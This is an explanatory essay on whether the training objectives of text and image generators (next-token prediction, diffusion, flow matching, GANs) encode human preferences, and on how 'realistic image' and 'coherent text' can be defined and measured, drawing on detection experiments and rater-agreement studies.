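# Does a generative model's training objective encode a human preference? The cases of image and text generation

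## What are image and text generators trained to do, and what would count as a human preference?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound resembling a large set of existing examples. Text generators write letters, essays and software. Image generators turn a short written description into a drawing or an image that looks like a photograph. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

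Developers build such a program by training a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, often billions. Training changes these settings a little at a time to lower or, in some designs, raise one measured quantity, called the training objective. If training lowers the objective, researchers usually call it the loss.

The basic training objective of an image or text generator does not mention realism or coherence. A text generator is trained to assign high probability to each next word in its training text, and many image generators are trained to estimate random noise accurately. Yet they produce faces with matching eyes and paragraphs that keep to their subject. Because people generally want realistic pictures and coherent prose, one could conclude that the objective indirectly encodes this preference. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make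 AI systems do what people intend, go further and suggest that if plain statistics captured this preference, they may capture others. Whether these claims are right depends on what the objectives measure and what it would mean for one of them to contain a preference.

### Predicting the next token

A text model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training the network receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the one that comes next. The procedure then looks up the token that the writer actually used and charges the model minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, one half costs 0.69, and one in a hundred costs 4.6. The settings shift slightly in whatever direction would have made the charge smaller, and the procedure moves on through the collection. Han, Pari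 and colleagues (2025), in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go*, write the goal as making this sum as large as possible over all the texts:

log P(token 1) + log P(token 2 | token 1) + log P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) + …

The vertical bar means "given". Flipping the sign and averaging over tokens gives the cross-entropy loss. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that each token's loss is also the least storage the token needs in a compressed file, for a reader who has the same model, so a better predictor is a better compressor. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

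Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is A in 70 per cent of cases, B in 20 and C in 10. These shares are the data distribution, the pattern of frequencies behind the training examples. One model might assign probabilities that match the shares, while another might put 98 per cent on A and 1 per cent each on B and C.

| Next word | Share in the data | Charge, matching model (nats) | Charge, 98-per-cent model (nats) |
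|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| B | 20% | 1.61 | 4.61 |
| C | 10% | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Average, weighted by share | | 0.80 | 1.40 |

The lopsided model's loss is a third of a nat lower when A appears but three nats higher when B does. No set of probabilities can bring the average loss below 0.80 nats here. This minimum is the entropy of the data, a measure of how varied they are. The lopsided model's average loss is roughly 0.6 nats above it, and this excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

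Suppose the next word in some context is A 70 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 10 per cent. A model that always answers A is right 70 per cent of the time, whereas one that draws its answers in those proportions is right only 54 per cent of the time. An objective that counted correct guesses would therefore train a model to always answer A. Cross-entropy instead trains it to reproduce the frequencies, including those of rare words, and the calculation does not use any information about whether A is a better word than C.

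### Removing noise

Most image generators took another route. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that a then little-used design, the diffusion model, could produce high-quality pictures. One training step goes like this. Take an image from the collection, pick one of 1,000 noise levels at random, and mix in that much random noise, like the static on an old television. Give the network the spoiled image and the noise level, and have it estimate the noise. The loss is the squared error:

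average of ‖ noise added − noise estimated ‖²

To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise. At each of 1,000 steps, it subtracts part of the estimated noise and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise.

Squared error favours averages, so it is not obvious why this should give sharp pictures. If a pixel is black (0) in 70 per cent of the training images and white (1) in the rest, and noise has completely hidden its original value, the estimate with the smallest expected error is 0.3, a dark grey that the pixel has in none of the images. A generator that stopped at this estimate would produce blurry pictures. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes the same fault in variational autoencoders, an older kind of model, whose pictures can blur as they converge on the mean of the pixels.

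A diffusion model avoids producing the average because it takes only a small step towards it, then adds noise and estimates again. As a picture forms, fewer possible originals remain compatible with it, so the estimate becomes sharper. If the network's estimates are perfect, the pixel ends up black in 70 per cent of runs and white in 30, so the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, as the text model does, but less directly.

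Flow matching is a newer, related method. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes blending an image and a sample of noise in the proportions 1 − t and t, then training the network to predict the noise minus the image, again under squared error. This difference acts as a velocity. Generation starts from pure noise (t = 1) and follows the predicted velocity backwards in small steps to a finished picture (t = 0). In this standard form, only the starting noise is random. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) treats denoising and flow matching as views of the same thing, a learned velocity field that carries noise to data.

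### The contest in a GAN

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, produces images without ever computing how probable each one is. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed it in 2014. Two networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives an image, which may come from the collection or from the generator, and outputs the probability D that it came from the collection. One formula serves for both:

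average of log D(real image) + average of log(1 − D(generated image))

Training adjusts the discriminator's settings to raise this quantity and the generator's to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the discriminator to police and the generator to counterfeiters, with both sides improving until nobody can tell forged notes from genuine ones.

Of the three objectives this one looks most like taste, since a network really does grade every picture. But consider what the grade measures. For any fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues proved, the best possible discriminator outputs

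D = data share ÷ (data share + generator share)

Let A, B and C now be three kinds of picture, again making up 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the collection, and suppose the generator produces A 98 per cent of the time. The best discriminator gives A a 42 per cent chance of being real, B 95 per cent and C 91 per cent. The generator can lower the formula's value by making more of B and C, which it produces too rarely. Once its shares match those of the collection, the best discriminator gives every picture a 50 per cent chance of being real and so no longer ranks any picture above another.

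That theory assumes networks of unlimited capacity. Goodfellow and colleagues say the proofs do not cover the networks people train in practice, and they warn that the generator can collapse onto too few different outputs.

### What the leading systems of 2026 use

Text generators are still trained to predict the next token, at least at first. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that today's methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He calls the predictor a "compressor", for the reason Greene gives. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its base models, which are models before any later tuning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses those figures to measure how fast prediction is improving. The loss is usually called log-perplexity.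 Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the matching model in the table has a perplexity of 2.2, the same as an even choice among 2.2 words.

A finished product has also been trained further after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture". The rest includes preference tuning, in which people's ratings shape the model directly. Image models also go through later stages of this sort. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes one that uses reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores for its own output.

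Image generators differ in their training objectives. Flow matching is widespread among models whose makers publish their methods, including Alibaba's Qwen-Image and *S1-Omni-Image* (2026), a scientific image generator that reuses Qwen-Image's weights. OpenAI (2025) describes the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, unlike its earlier DALL·E, which was a diffusion model. An autoregressive generator builds a picture piece by piece, each piece conditional on those before it, much as a text model builds a sentence. Images 2.6 may descend from the same design, but this is only a reasonable guess. Google DeepMind describes its *Nano Banana* image models as "built on Gemini", the company's family of general models, but that description doesn't specify the objective. GANs have lost the lead they once had, a change reflected in the title of a 2021 paper, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image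 Synthesis*.

Nobody writes a human preference into the basic objectives, or into those of many working systems, but some recent objectives include a small amount of human judgement. In two of its training settings, *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) adds a term called LPIPS to flow matching, with a weight of 0.1. LPIPS measures how alike two images look, and it was calibrated on people's judgements of similarity.

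### Sampling and maximising

Next-token prediction, denoising and GAN training all aim to produce a model that reproduces the data distribution. How to generate outputs from the trained model is a separate decision. Sampling draws an output at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, while maximising searches for the output with the highest score. When the score is likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to an output, the highest-scoring output is the mode.

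The two methods can give very different results. If the choice among A, B and C is made ten times independently to form a toy sentence, the most probable string is ten As, at about 2.8 per cent. Any particular string with seven As, two Bs and a C has a probability of only 0.03 per cent, but the 360 such strings together account for 12 per cent of samples. With a hundred choices, the string of all As is still the most probable, but it almost never appears. Sampling instead produces typical output, whose likelihood is close to the average for samples. Many products use a method between the two, sampling from probabilities that their developers have sharpened.

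If the output a model "favours" is the mode, the model may almost never produce it in ordinary use. Training did not push the model towards always giving the mode either, since the 98-per-cent model comes much closer to doing that and has the worse loss.

### What a preference would be

A human preference is a person's or a group's ranking of possible outputs from worse to better. People are not perfectly consistent when they compare two outputs, so researchers need a rule that connects a ranking to actual choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each output a number r, its reward. Then

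P(a chosen over b) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Under the formula, people choose a and b equally often if the two have equal rewards. If a's reward is higher by 1, they choose a 73 per cent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, they choose it 88 per cent of the time. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. It also follows that if people choose a over b 73 per cent of the time, and b over c equally often, they will choose a over c 88 per cent of the time, but real choices may not fit this pattern. For example, a majority may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, even when every voter is consistent, and no set of rewards can fit those preferences.

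An imitative training objective such as cross-entropy is not itself a preference, because it scores a model against a dataset, whereas a preference scores outputs. During ordinary next-token training, the model does not generate any text; the procedure only checks the probabilities it assigns to existing text. Han and colleagues contrast this with reward-based training, in which the model generates an output, the output receives a score, and training raises the expected score. Here the objective does score outputs. For imitative objectives, we have to restate the claim that "the objective encodes a preference" before it can be true or false, and there are at least three ways to do so.

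In the weakest sense, the design sense, an objective encodes a human preference because developers chose it for what it produces. That is hard to deny, and sometimes the choice is documented. Ho and colleagues derived their loss from a bound on likelihood, then found that a simplified version, without the weights between noise levels, gave slightly worse likelihood figures but much better pictures. It improved the score on FID, an automatic measure of the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better), and they recommended it. But the preference was their own, and it lay as much in the choice of data as in the formula, since the same loss applied to images of television static would train a model to generate static.

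In the ranking sense, the claim means that one can use the trained model to rank outputs. For a text model, one can rank them directly by likelihood. Ranking images is harder, since Ho and colleagues' training uses a bound on likelihood and a GAN has no explicit likelihood. Even when a ranking is easy to compute, it is little evidence of a preference. A weather forecast that gives a 70 per cent chance of rain ranks rain above sunshine, but this doesn't mean that anyone likes rain. Turning probabilities into a reward function, which gives each output a score to be maximised, requires further assumptions.

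The agreement sense is the most demanding, because it requires the ranking to match people's judgement, including on outputs unlike the training data. Bradley–Terry makes this testable, since people should choose a over b more often the further a's computed reward exceeds b's. An objective may well encode a human preference in one of the three senses but not another. For example, developers may have chosen the objective carefully, and a ranking may follow directly from the model, while readers like C best because they are tired of A.

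The clause about unfamiliar outputs is important because the loss depends only on the probabilities of words that occurred in the data. We can add two more words to the example, D and E, that never occur. One model gives D a probability of one in a million and E one in a billion, and another model reverses them. If the two models agree on A, B and C, their losses are identical, yet people may strongly prefer D to E or E to D. A search through a very large space for the highest-scoring output is likely to end up among candidates like these, whose ranking was never checked against the data.

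## Is "a realistic image" a well-defined idea?

We need to define "realistic" before we can ask whether a training objective agrees with a preference for realistic images. The term has two usual definitions. Under the distributional definition, an image is realistic if it could have come from the distribution of real photographs. Under the observer definition, it is realistic if suitable observers would take it for a photograph.

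Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, adopts the distributional definition and points out that it makes realism relative to a reference. A scanned handwritten digit is realistic as a member of a collection of scanned digits but not as a photograph of nature. The observer definition makes realism a response-dependent concept, meaning it applies to a thing because suitable observers would respond to it in a certain way. "Funny" is such a concept, since a joke that could never amuse anyone is not funny. Weight is not response-dependent, since a two-kilogram stone would still weigh two kilograms if everyone who lifted it guessed three.

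Neither definition depends on whether a camera took the picture. Under the distributional definition, a real photograph badly blurred by a shaking hand is realistic if the reference set includes ordinary snapshots, many of which have the same fault, but unrealistic if the reference set consists of studio portraits. Under the observer definition, the answer depends on the viewers. Most people know what camera shake looks like, but a suspicious viewer may think the blur hides a generator's mistakes. If suitable observers react this way, the photograph is unrealistic.

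A fake image with no flaws is realistic on both the observer definition and the distributional one. If no viewer can find a fault in a fake, but its pixels lack the faint grain that a camera sensor leaves, it is realistic only on the observer definition.

### Three tests that fail on a single image

Theis explains why the usual functions for scoring realism do not work, even though the distributional definition looks like the more objective of the two. Under that definition, it should be possible to write a function that gives realistic images a low score and unrealistic ones a high score.

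Likelihood is the most obvious measure of realism, but the most probable output can be as unusual as a string of ten As. If a simulated coin is very slightly biased towards heads, its most probable sequence is all heads. Counting the heads would expose a program that printed only heads, but would miss one that alternated heads and tails. We could keep adding tests, but a test for every particular sequence would reject everything, because each long sequence is about as improbable as any other. For images with continuous pixel values, likelihood is also a density, which depends on the scale of measurement, so putting brightness on a logarithmic scale can change which of two images scores higher.

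Typicality, meaning a likelihood close to the average for samples, does better because large samples nearly always have it, but many other things have it too. Every sequence of ten tosses of a fair coin has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so ten tails in a row are exactly as typical as a mixed sequence of heads and tails. Theis gives a second example in which the reference distribution is random noise. Adjusting a picture until it is typical of that noise changes only its contrast and leaves any shapes intact.

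To calculate an image's likelihood or typicality, we assume that it came from the reference distribution. But we want to know whether it did, and that depends on what else could have produced it.

A divergence, such as the KL divergence, compares two sources of images. If the divergence between a generator and the reference is zero, nobody can tell their outputs apart, however many examples they see. But a divergence describes a generator rather than an image. A program that outputs the same excellent photograph every time is very far from the distribution of photographs, even though nothing is wrong with the picture. A GAN's discriminator does score single images, but the optimal discriminator's score for an image depends on how often the generator produces it, which someone with a single picture of unknown origin cannot know.

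### The universal critic

Theis takes his own answer from algorithmic information theory, which studies when a string of digits counts as random:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

The first term is the number of bits needed to store image x in a code designed for the reference distribution P. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x. If x came from P, no program should describe it in far fewer bits than that code does. A large U means that such a program exists, so x probably has some other, simpler origin.

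For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the first term is always 1,000 bits. A program that prints 1,000 heads might be only 100 bits long, so that sequence would score 900. For nearly all jumbled sequences, the shortest program is about as long as the sequence itself, so the score is near or below zero. In general, at most one in 2ᵏ samples from P scores k or more, so a score of 20 or more comes up less than once in a million samples.

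Mathematicians call this quantity randomness deficiency. Theis calls it a universal critic because, unlike a discriminator, it requires no knowledge of the generator. K(x) in effect represents a mixture of every source a computer could simulate, weighted towards simpler ones, and the score compares P with all of them at once. It marks a flat grey image as unrealistic because a very short program can draw one, even though a model of natural images may well give it a high likelihood. It also marks television static as unrealistic, but not a training photograph that a generator has memorised and reproduced. Theis accepts this because such a photograph is realistic.

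No computer can calculate the universal critic exactly. Finding the shortest program for an image requires running every shorter program to see what it outputs, but some programs never stop, and no general procedure can identify all of the ones that don't.

The size of a compressed file, in a format such as PNG, is a rough substitute for K(x). Theis cites 2020 work by Serrà and colleagues, who used this substitute and detected images from outside a model's training data much better. A short file proves that a short description exists, so the substitute can show that an image is unrealistic, but it cannot show that an image is realistic, because the compression method may have missed a shorter description. The definition of K(x) also depends on the choice of programming language, which can change the length of the shortest program by up to a constant. For a single image, that constant could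 change whether the image counts as realistic.

### Algorithmic realism

In *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025) apply a standard of realism that nobody can compute to lossy compression, in which a program stores an image in fewer bits than an exact copy needs and later reconstructs something close to it. Much earlier theory required the distribution of the reconstructions to match that of the originals. Hamdi and colleagues object that this requirement fits human vision poorly. People quickly spot what is wrong with one picture, but they could not tell by eye that a stream of pictures came from a very large fixed set, or that it was slightly easier to compress than natural images are.

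In their alternative, a critic is any rule δ that gives scores to images and meets the condition

sum over all images of P(x) · 2^δ(x) ≤ 1

The condition limits how often a critic can give high scores to genuine images. A compression scheme has algorithmic realism if, for every computable critic, the average score of its reconstructions stays below some ceiling as the images grow larger. Because one can list all the computable critics, one can merge them into a universal critic whose score is never more than a constant below any of theirs. A scheme that meets the condition for the universal critic therefore meets it for any weaker one, "such as a human observer". Hamdi and colleagues prove that such schemes exist and can be as compact as the earlier theory allowed, as long as the critic does not examine impractically large batches of images. The proof does not require running the critic.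 Cryptographers reason similarly when they prove a system secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

This seems to make the observer definition a weaker version of the distributional one, but only for a certain kind of observer. The constant differs from critic to critic, and the main result concerns ever larger images, so it gives no precise guarantee for one viewer and one picture. Real viewers can also be poor critics. If someone calls a third of genuine photographs fake, the condition above limits the score for that verdict to about 1.6. This person will reject excellent images too, and the theorem does not rule this out.

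### Which images pass as photographs

Experiments on people show that this problem is real. In the best-known one, reported in *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 White American adults portraits of White people, 50 of them photographs and 50 generated by StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2020. Participants judged the generated faces human 65.9 per cent of the time and the real ones 51.1 per cent. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment and found the same effect for White faces (69.5 against 52.2 per cent) but not for other faces (50.5 against 51.3).

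If those participants were suitable observers, the generated faces were more realistic than the photographs. Yet a classifier could tell the two kinds apart using ratings from another 610 people, who did not know that any of the faces were artificial. Each person rated faces on one of 14 attributes, such as symmetry or how memorable they were, and the classifier sorted 94 per cent of the faces correctly from the average ratings alone. The generated faces were more average, more familiar and less memorable. The first group had taken familiarity and good proportions as signs that a face was real, but in this set they indicated that StyleGAN2 had generated it. Miller and colleagues suspect that the effect was limited to White faces because about 69 per cent of StyleGAN2's training faces were White, but they did not test this by training a GAN on a different mixture.

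The effect does not extend to every newer generator. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, showed 40 faces for 2.75 seconds each to 172 people aged 18 to 30. Half the faces came from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Participants called 74 per cent of the real faces real, but only 43 per cent of the generated ones. They were right 65.5 per cent of the time overall.

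Images from newer generators can even be easier to detect. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 524 people to one of five generators. Participants judged ten images, one at a time, before a short training course and ten after it. The table gives the accuracy of participants whose course covered the faults of the generator they were assigned. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

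| Generator | Type | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 58.0% | 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | GAN | 65.1% | 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | GAN | 70.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5 | Multimodal language model | 82.0% | 93.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Diffusion model | 89.4% | 97.4% |

More than half of the GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion images that the researchers examined had an "overly perfect and idealized" look, which they think untrained viewers notice easily. StyleGAN2's faults were smaller, such as mismatched earrings or hair that merged with the skin. The comparison may be a little unfair to the newer systems, though, because the real photographs came from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), the collection that developers used to train StyleGAN2. GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion received only written requests for photorealistic portraits, so their images may have differed from the look of that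 collection more than from the look of photographs in general.

How accurately people tell generated images from photographs depends heavily on which images they are shown. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 adults each judged 20 portraits from FFHQ, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and were right 85.2 per cent of the time. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) chose 120 difficult cases that set Midjourney images against photographs from the web, and his 165 users were right only 54 per cent of the time. Older results also vary widely. *What you see is not what you get anymore* lists one study in which 3,002 people scored slightly below chance on images and another in which 50,444 people were right about three quarters of the time.

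Portraits may be a special case, since people are experts on faces. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, instead used pictures of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They collected 200 genuine photographs, some with motion blur or poor framing, and had six generators each produce a counterpart to each photograph. Their 136 participants judged 20 images each and were right 64.8 per cent of the time, excluding "unsure" answers. Participants recognised 93.0 per cent of the fakes from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5 per cent of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

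Tan and colleagues call the result for Gemini indistinguishable from chance. That slightly understates participants' accuracy. Participants called only 35.8 per cent of the genuine photographs fake, so given equal numbers of genuine photographs and Gemini images, they would have been right about 56 per cent of the time. Still, they often mistook genuine photographs for fakes, including 51.3 per cent of those of receipts.

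### Who is a suitable observer?

The observer definition refers to suitable observers, so it can exclude some of this variation. We do the same with colour. A tomato is red because it looks red to people with normal sight in daylight, even though it looks grey at night.

The normal conditions for judging realism are harder to specify. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell from 88.5 per cent among people in their twenties to 65.9 per cent among those in their sixties. Kim and Kim found that people on computers scored 3.65 percentage points higher than people on phones. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, participants caught more fakes when they saw the image next to two real photographs of the same person. Expectations also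 matter. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) called 63 per cent of images fake at the start, but this suspicion faded after a few images.

Training also affects whether people find an image realistic. A 30-minute lesson made US intelligence analysts better at telling real images from generated ones, according to *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated* (2026). But when Guo and colleagues gave people a general course on the faults of all five generators, their accuracy on single images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 fell from 88.0 to 81.2 per cent. The same picture can therefore be realistic one month and unrealistic the next, because realism, unlike colour, depends on what observers have been taught.

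Machines can also act as observers. Kim, Kim and colleagues had 19 AI models judge whether portraits from the earlier experiment were real or generated. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for people. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also labelled 22.7 per cent of the real photographs as fake. Llama 4 Maverick judged nearly all of the real photographs to be real, but also about 91 per cent of the portraits from ChatGPT-4o.

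These scores are evidence about the distributional definition as well. Suppose that an image is equally likely to be real or generated. As Theis notes, the best possible observer is then right with probability

½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. An accuracy of 92.8 per cent therefore implies a distance of roughly 0.86 or more between the real and generated portraits in that experiment. An accuracy of 50 per cent implies nothing about the distance, because a better observer might still tell the two apart.

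### How much of the standard people choose

In most of these face experiments, "real" meant "from FFHQ", a dataset of portraits that people had posted on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Tan and colleagues chose their genuine photographs by hand and left out professional shots with ideal lighting or softly blurred backgrounds. A polished advertising photograph would look out of place by that standard, even though it is real. The "overly perfect" look that revealed so many images as generated in Guo and colleagues' experiment is also a fault if the standard is Flickr portraits, but might not be if the standard were a fashion magazine.

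Every reference distribution of photographs contains choices like these. One can write the probability of a photograph as a product:

P(photograph) = P(someone takes and keeps this shot) × P(the camera records these pixels | this shot)

Physics mostly determines the second factor. Shadows fall away from the light and distant objects look smaller regardless of what the photographer wants, although manufacturers decide how a camera sharpens and colours its pictures. The first factor depends almost entirely on human choices. People photograph faces more often than pavements, wait for a smile, put the subject in the frame and delete the failures. A generator that matches the distribution reproduces these habits as well as the optics.

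The two definitions probably agree as often as they do because people learned to see in the same world that cameras record. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, asked 864 people how different the faces in each pair looked and compared the answers with the output of six neural networks. Networks trained on natural photographs usually matched people better than those trained on synthetic faces. Theis suggests that one could model a human observer as a universal critic that considers fewer rival explanations for an image. On that view, an observer who keeps learning moves closer to the distributional standard but never reaches it.

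Once we choose a set of reference photographs, a generator's distance from them is a definite quantity that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of its pictures. The universal critic's score for a single image is also definite, up to a constant, but in practice we can sometimes show that an image is unrealistic and never that it is realistic. Whether an image passes for a photograph depends on the observer, what they have learned and what they can compare it with. People choosing between two pictures can respond only to differences they see, so any preference they show for realism is for realism in the observer's sense. Training on photographs instead brings a generator closer to the reference distribution. If that distribution consists of everything people photograph, a blurred snapshot of a thumb is realistic in this sense.

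## Is "coherent text" a well-defined idea?

Linguists use "coherence" for the way the contents of a text fit together, and "cohesion" for the visible links between its sentences, such as pronouns, repeated words and connectives like "however". In *Cohesion in English* (1976), M. A. K. Halliday and Ruqaiya Hasan define a cohesive tie as a pair of elements in different sentences, one of which presupposes the other. If one sentence mentions "a doctor" and the next begins with "she", meaning the doctor, then "she" presupposes "a doctor" and the two form a tie.

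A passage can have plenty of ties and still make no sense:

> My aunt keeps bees. Bees can see ultraviolet light. This light fades curtains, so she bought hers in Leeds. Leeds, however, has a large railway station.

Every sentence after the first repeats a word from the one before, and "she" refers back to the aunt. But faded curtains are no reason to shop in Leeds, and the station doesn't contrast with anything. The next passage has almost no ties:

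> The river came over the road at six. We slept at the school.

Readers have no trouble with it, because they infer that the flood kept the speakers from getting home.

Hobbs (1979), in *Coherence and coreference*, builds a definition on such inferences. Inferences from one part of a text connect it to the next in one of several ways, called coherence relations. Dahlgren (1998), in *Lexical Marking and the Recovery of Discourse Structure*, lists eight of them, including cause, contrast, background and goal, and shows that each can occur without a connective. In her example "Fred died. Harry stabbed him", the second sentence gives the cause of Fred's death. The reader also has to work out who "him" is. Hobbs argues that readers often assume two expressions refer to the same person because that makes the passage coherent. The tie between "Fred" and "him" is therefore partly a result of coherence.

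Connectives are often missing from real texts too. Dahlgren divided texts into segments and found a cue phrase at 41 per cent of the boundaries in a novel, but at only 16 per cent of those in newspaper commentary.

### Measuring coherence without a reader

If coherence could be measured from the text alone, it would be as well defined as a generator's distance from a set of photographs. One early idea was to count cohesive ties. Tierney and Mosenthal (1981), in *The Cohesion Concept's Relationship to the Coherence of Text*, had 12 students in their last year of school write essays about the novelist Nathaniel Hawthorne, all from the same outlines. Three teachers of college rhetoric ranked the essays by coherence, and the researchers calculated the proportion of each kind of tie in each essay. They found no relation between the rankings and these proportions.

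With only 12 essays on each topic, the experiment could easily have missed a weak relation. Tierney and Mosenthal also give a more convincing argument, which they take from the linguists Morgan and Sellner. A coherent biography of Churchill mentions Churchill often because he is its subject, but adding his name to a muddled biography would not make it coherent. *Cohesion Is Not Coherence* (Carrell, 1982) also criticised the use of cohesion as a measure of coherence.

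A later method took well-edited texts, shuffled their sentences and tested whether a program could pick out the original. Some programs did so about 90 per cent of the time. Lai and Tetreault (2018), in *Discourse Coherence in the Wild*, doubted that this had much to do with coherence, since people who write badly don't write shuffled versions of good texts. They collected 4,800 forum posts, emails and business reviews and trained programs to predict whether experts would rate each one's coherence low, medium or high. One program ignored the order of the sentences, yet its accuracy was within three percentage points of the best program's on every kind of text. All the programs did poorly, with accuracies of at most about 61 per cent.

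### What the reader supplies

Dahlgren defines a text as coherent to the extent that a "qualified reader", meaning one with the necessary background knowledge, can build a mental model of the events in it. This makes coherence response-dependent, like realism under the observer definition.

In one email from Hillary Clinton's office in Lai and Tetreault's collection, the writer jokes that their alibi depends on the snow and the secret service, then asks about a mask and possible copycats. The recipient presumably knew what the email was about, but the raters, who saw it without the rest of the exchange, gave it a low rating. Lai and Tetreault name missing information as a main reason for low ratings of these emails. The same text could therefore be coherent to its recipient and incoherent to a rater, without either being mistaken.

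Whether a text is coherent also depends on its purpose. "Eggs, bleach, a birthday card" makes sense as a shopping list but not as an answer to a question about the French Revolution. In *Why Is Discourse Coherent?* (Hobbs, 1978), coherence relations correspond to the tasks involved in communicating, which include relating a message to the goals of the conversation. Readers' conventions matter too. Ann Johns, who taught writing at San Diego State University, says English-speaking readers consider a text coherent when it meets their expectations about how a topic is organised and developed. Readers used to other conventions may expect something else.

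Realism can be assessed without asking observers, by comparing images with a chosen set of photographs. Human writing can't serve as the same kind of standard for coherence, because much of it is incoherent. Lai and Tetreault's experts gave low ratings to 47 per cent of the forum posts in the training portion of the collection, and to between 27 and 30 per cent of the emails and reviews. A blurred snapshot can count as realistic because ordinary snapshots are often blurred, but a rambling forum post isn't coherent just because other posts ramble too. If a text model reproduced the distribution of these posts perfectly, experts would give low ratings to nearly half of its posts. Developers could train on carefully edited writing instead, but someone would have to judge which writing is good enough.

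### How well raters agree

A concept that depends on readers can still be a usable target if readers respond in much the same way. Researchers measure this with statistics that allow for lucky matches. The simplest is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters each call half the texts coherent, they will agree on half of them by chance. If they agree on three quarters, kappa is 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC) are calculated differently, but 1 also means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean hardly any. The figures below come from different statistics and rating scales, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

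Lai and Tetreault told their raters that a highly coherent text is easy to understand, is well organised and contains only details that support its main point, and asked them to ignore spelling and grammar. Agreement among 13 experienced raters ranged from an ICC of 0.30 for business reviews to 0.56 for forum posts. Among untrained online workers, it was only 0.11 to 0.27. The experts had practised and received feedback beforehand, which probably helped them interpret the instructions the same way.

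Researchers have used "coherence" to mean different things. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, examined 165 papers in which people assessed generated text. The papers used 204 names for what Howcroft and colleagues considered 71 distinct qualities, and just over half of the papers defined none of the qualities they measured. "Fluency" had 15 meanings and "coherence" had eight, including good ordering, appropriate content, and a combination of fluency and grammar. These counts are uncertain because annotators often disagreed about which quality a paper had measured. In a test of a late version of the classification scheme, agreement on this question (alpha) was only 0.25, even among the five annotators who agreed best.

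Recent results are mixed. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors marked faults in short answers and in news articles written by people or by models such as Claude and GPT-4o. In the articles, between 64 and 80 per cent of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages another had marked. But the editors often gave the faults different labels. For the label "coherence", which covered poor sentence structure and organisation, their agreement measured by kappa was 0.11. It was 0.51 by Gwet's AC₁, which Shaib and colleagues trust more because it is less sensitive to how often each editor uses a label. During a practice round, most disagreements were about terminology and how many labels to apply, and fewer were about which passages were faulty.

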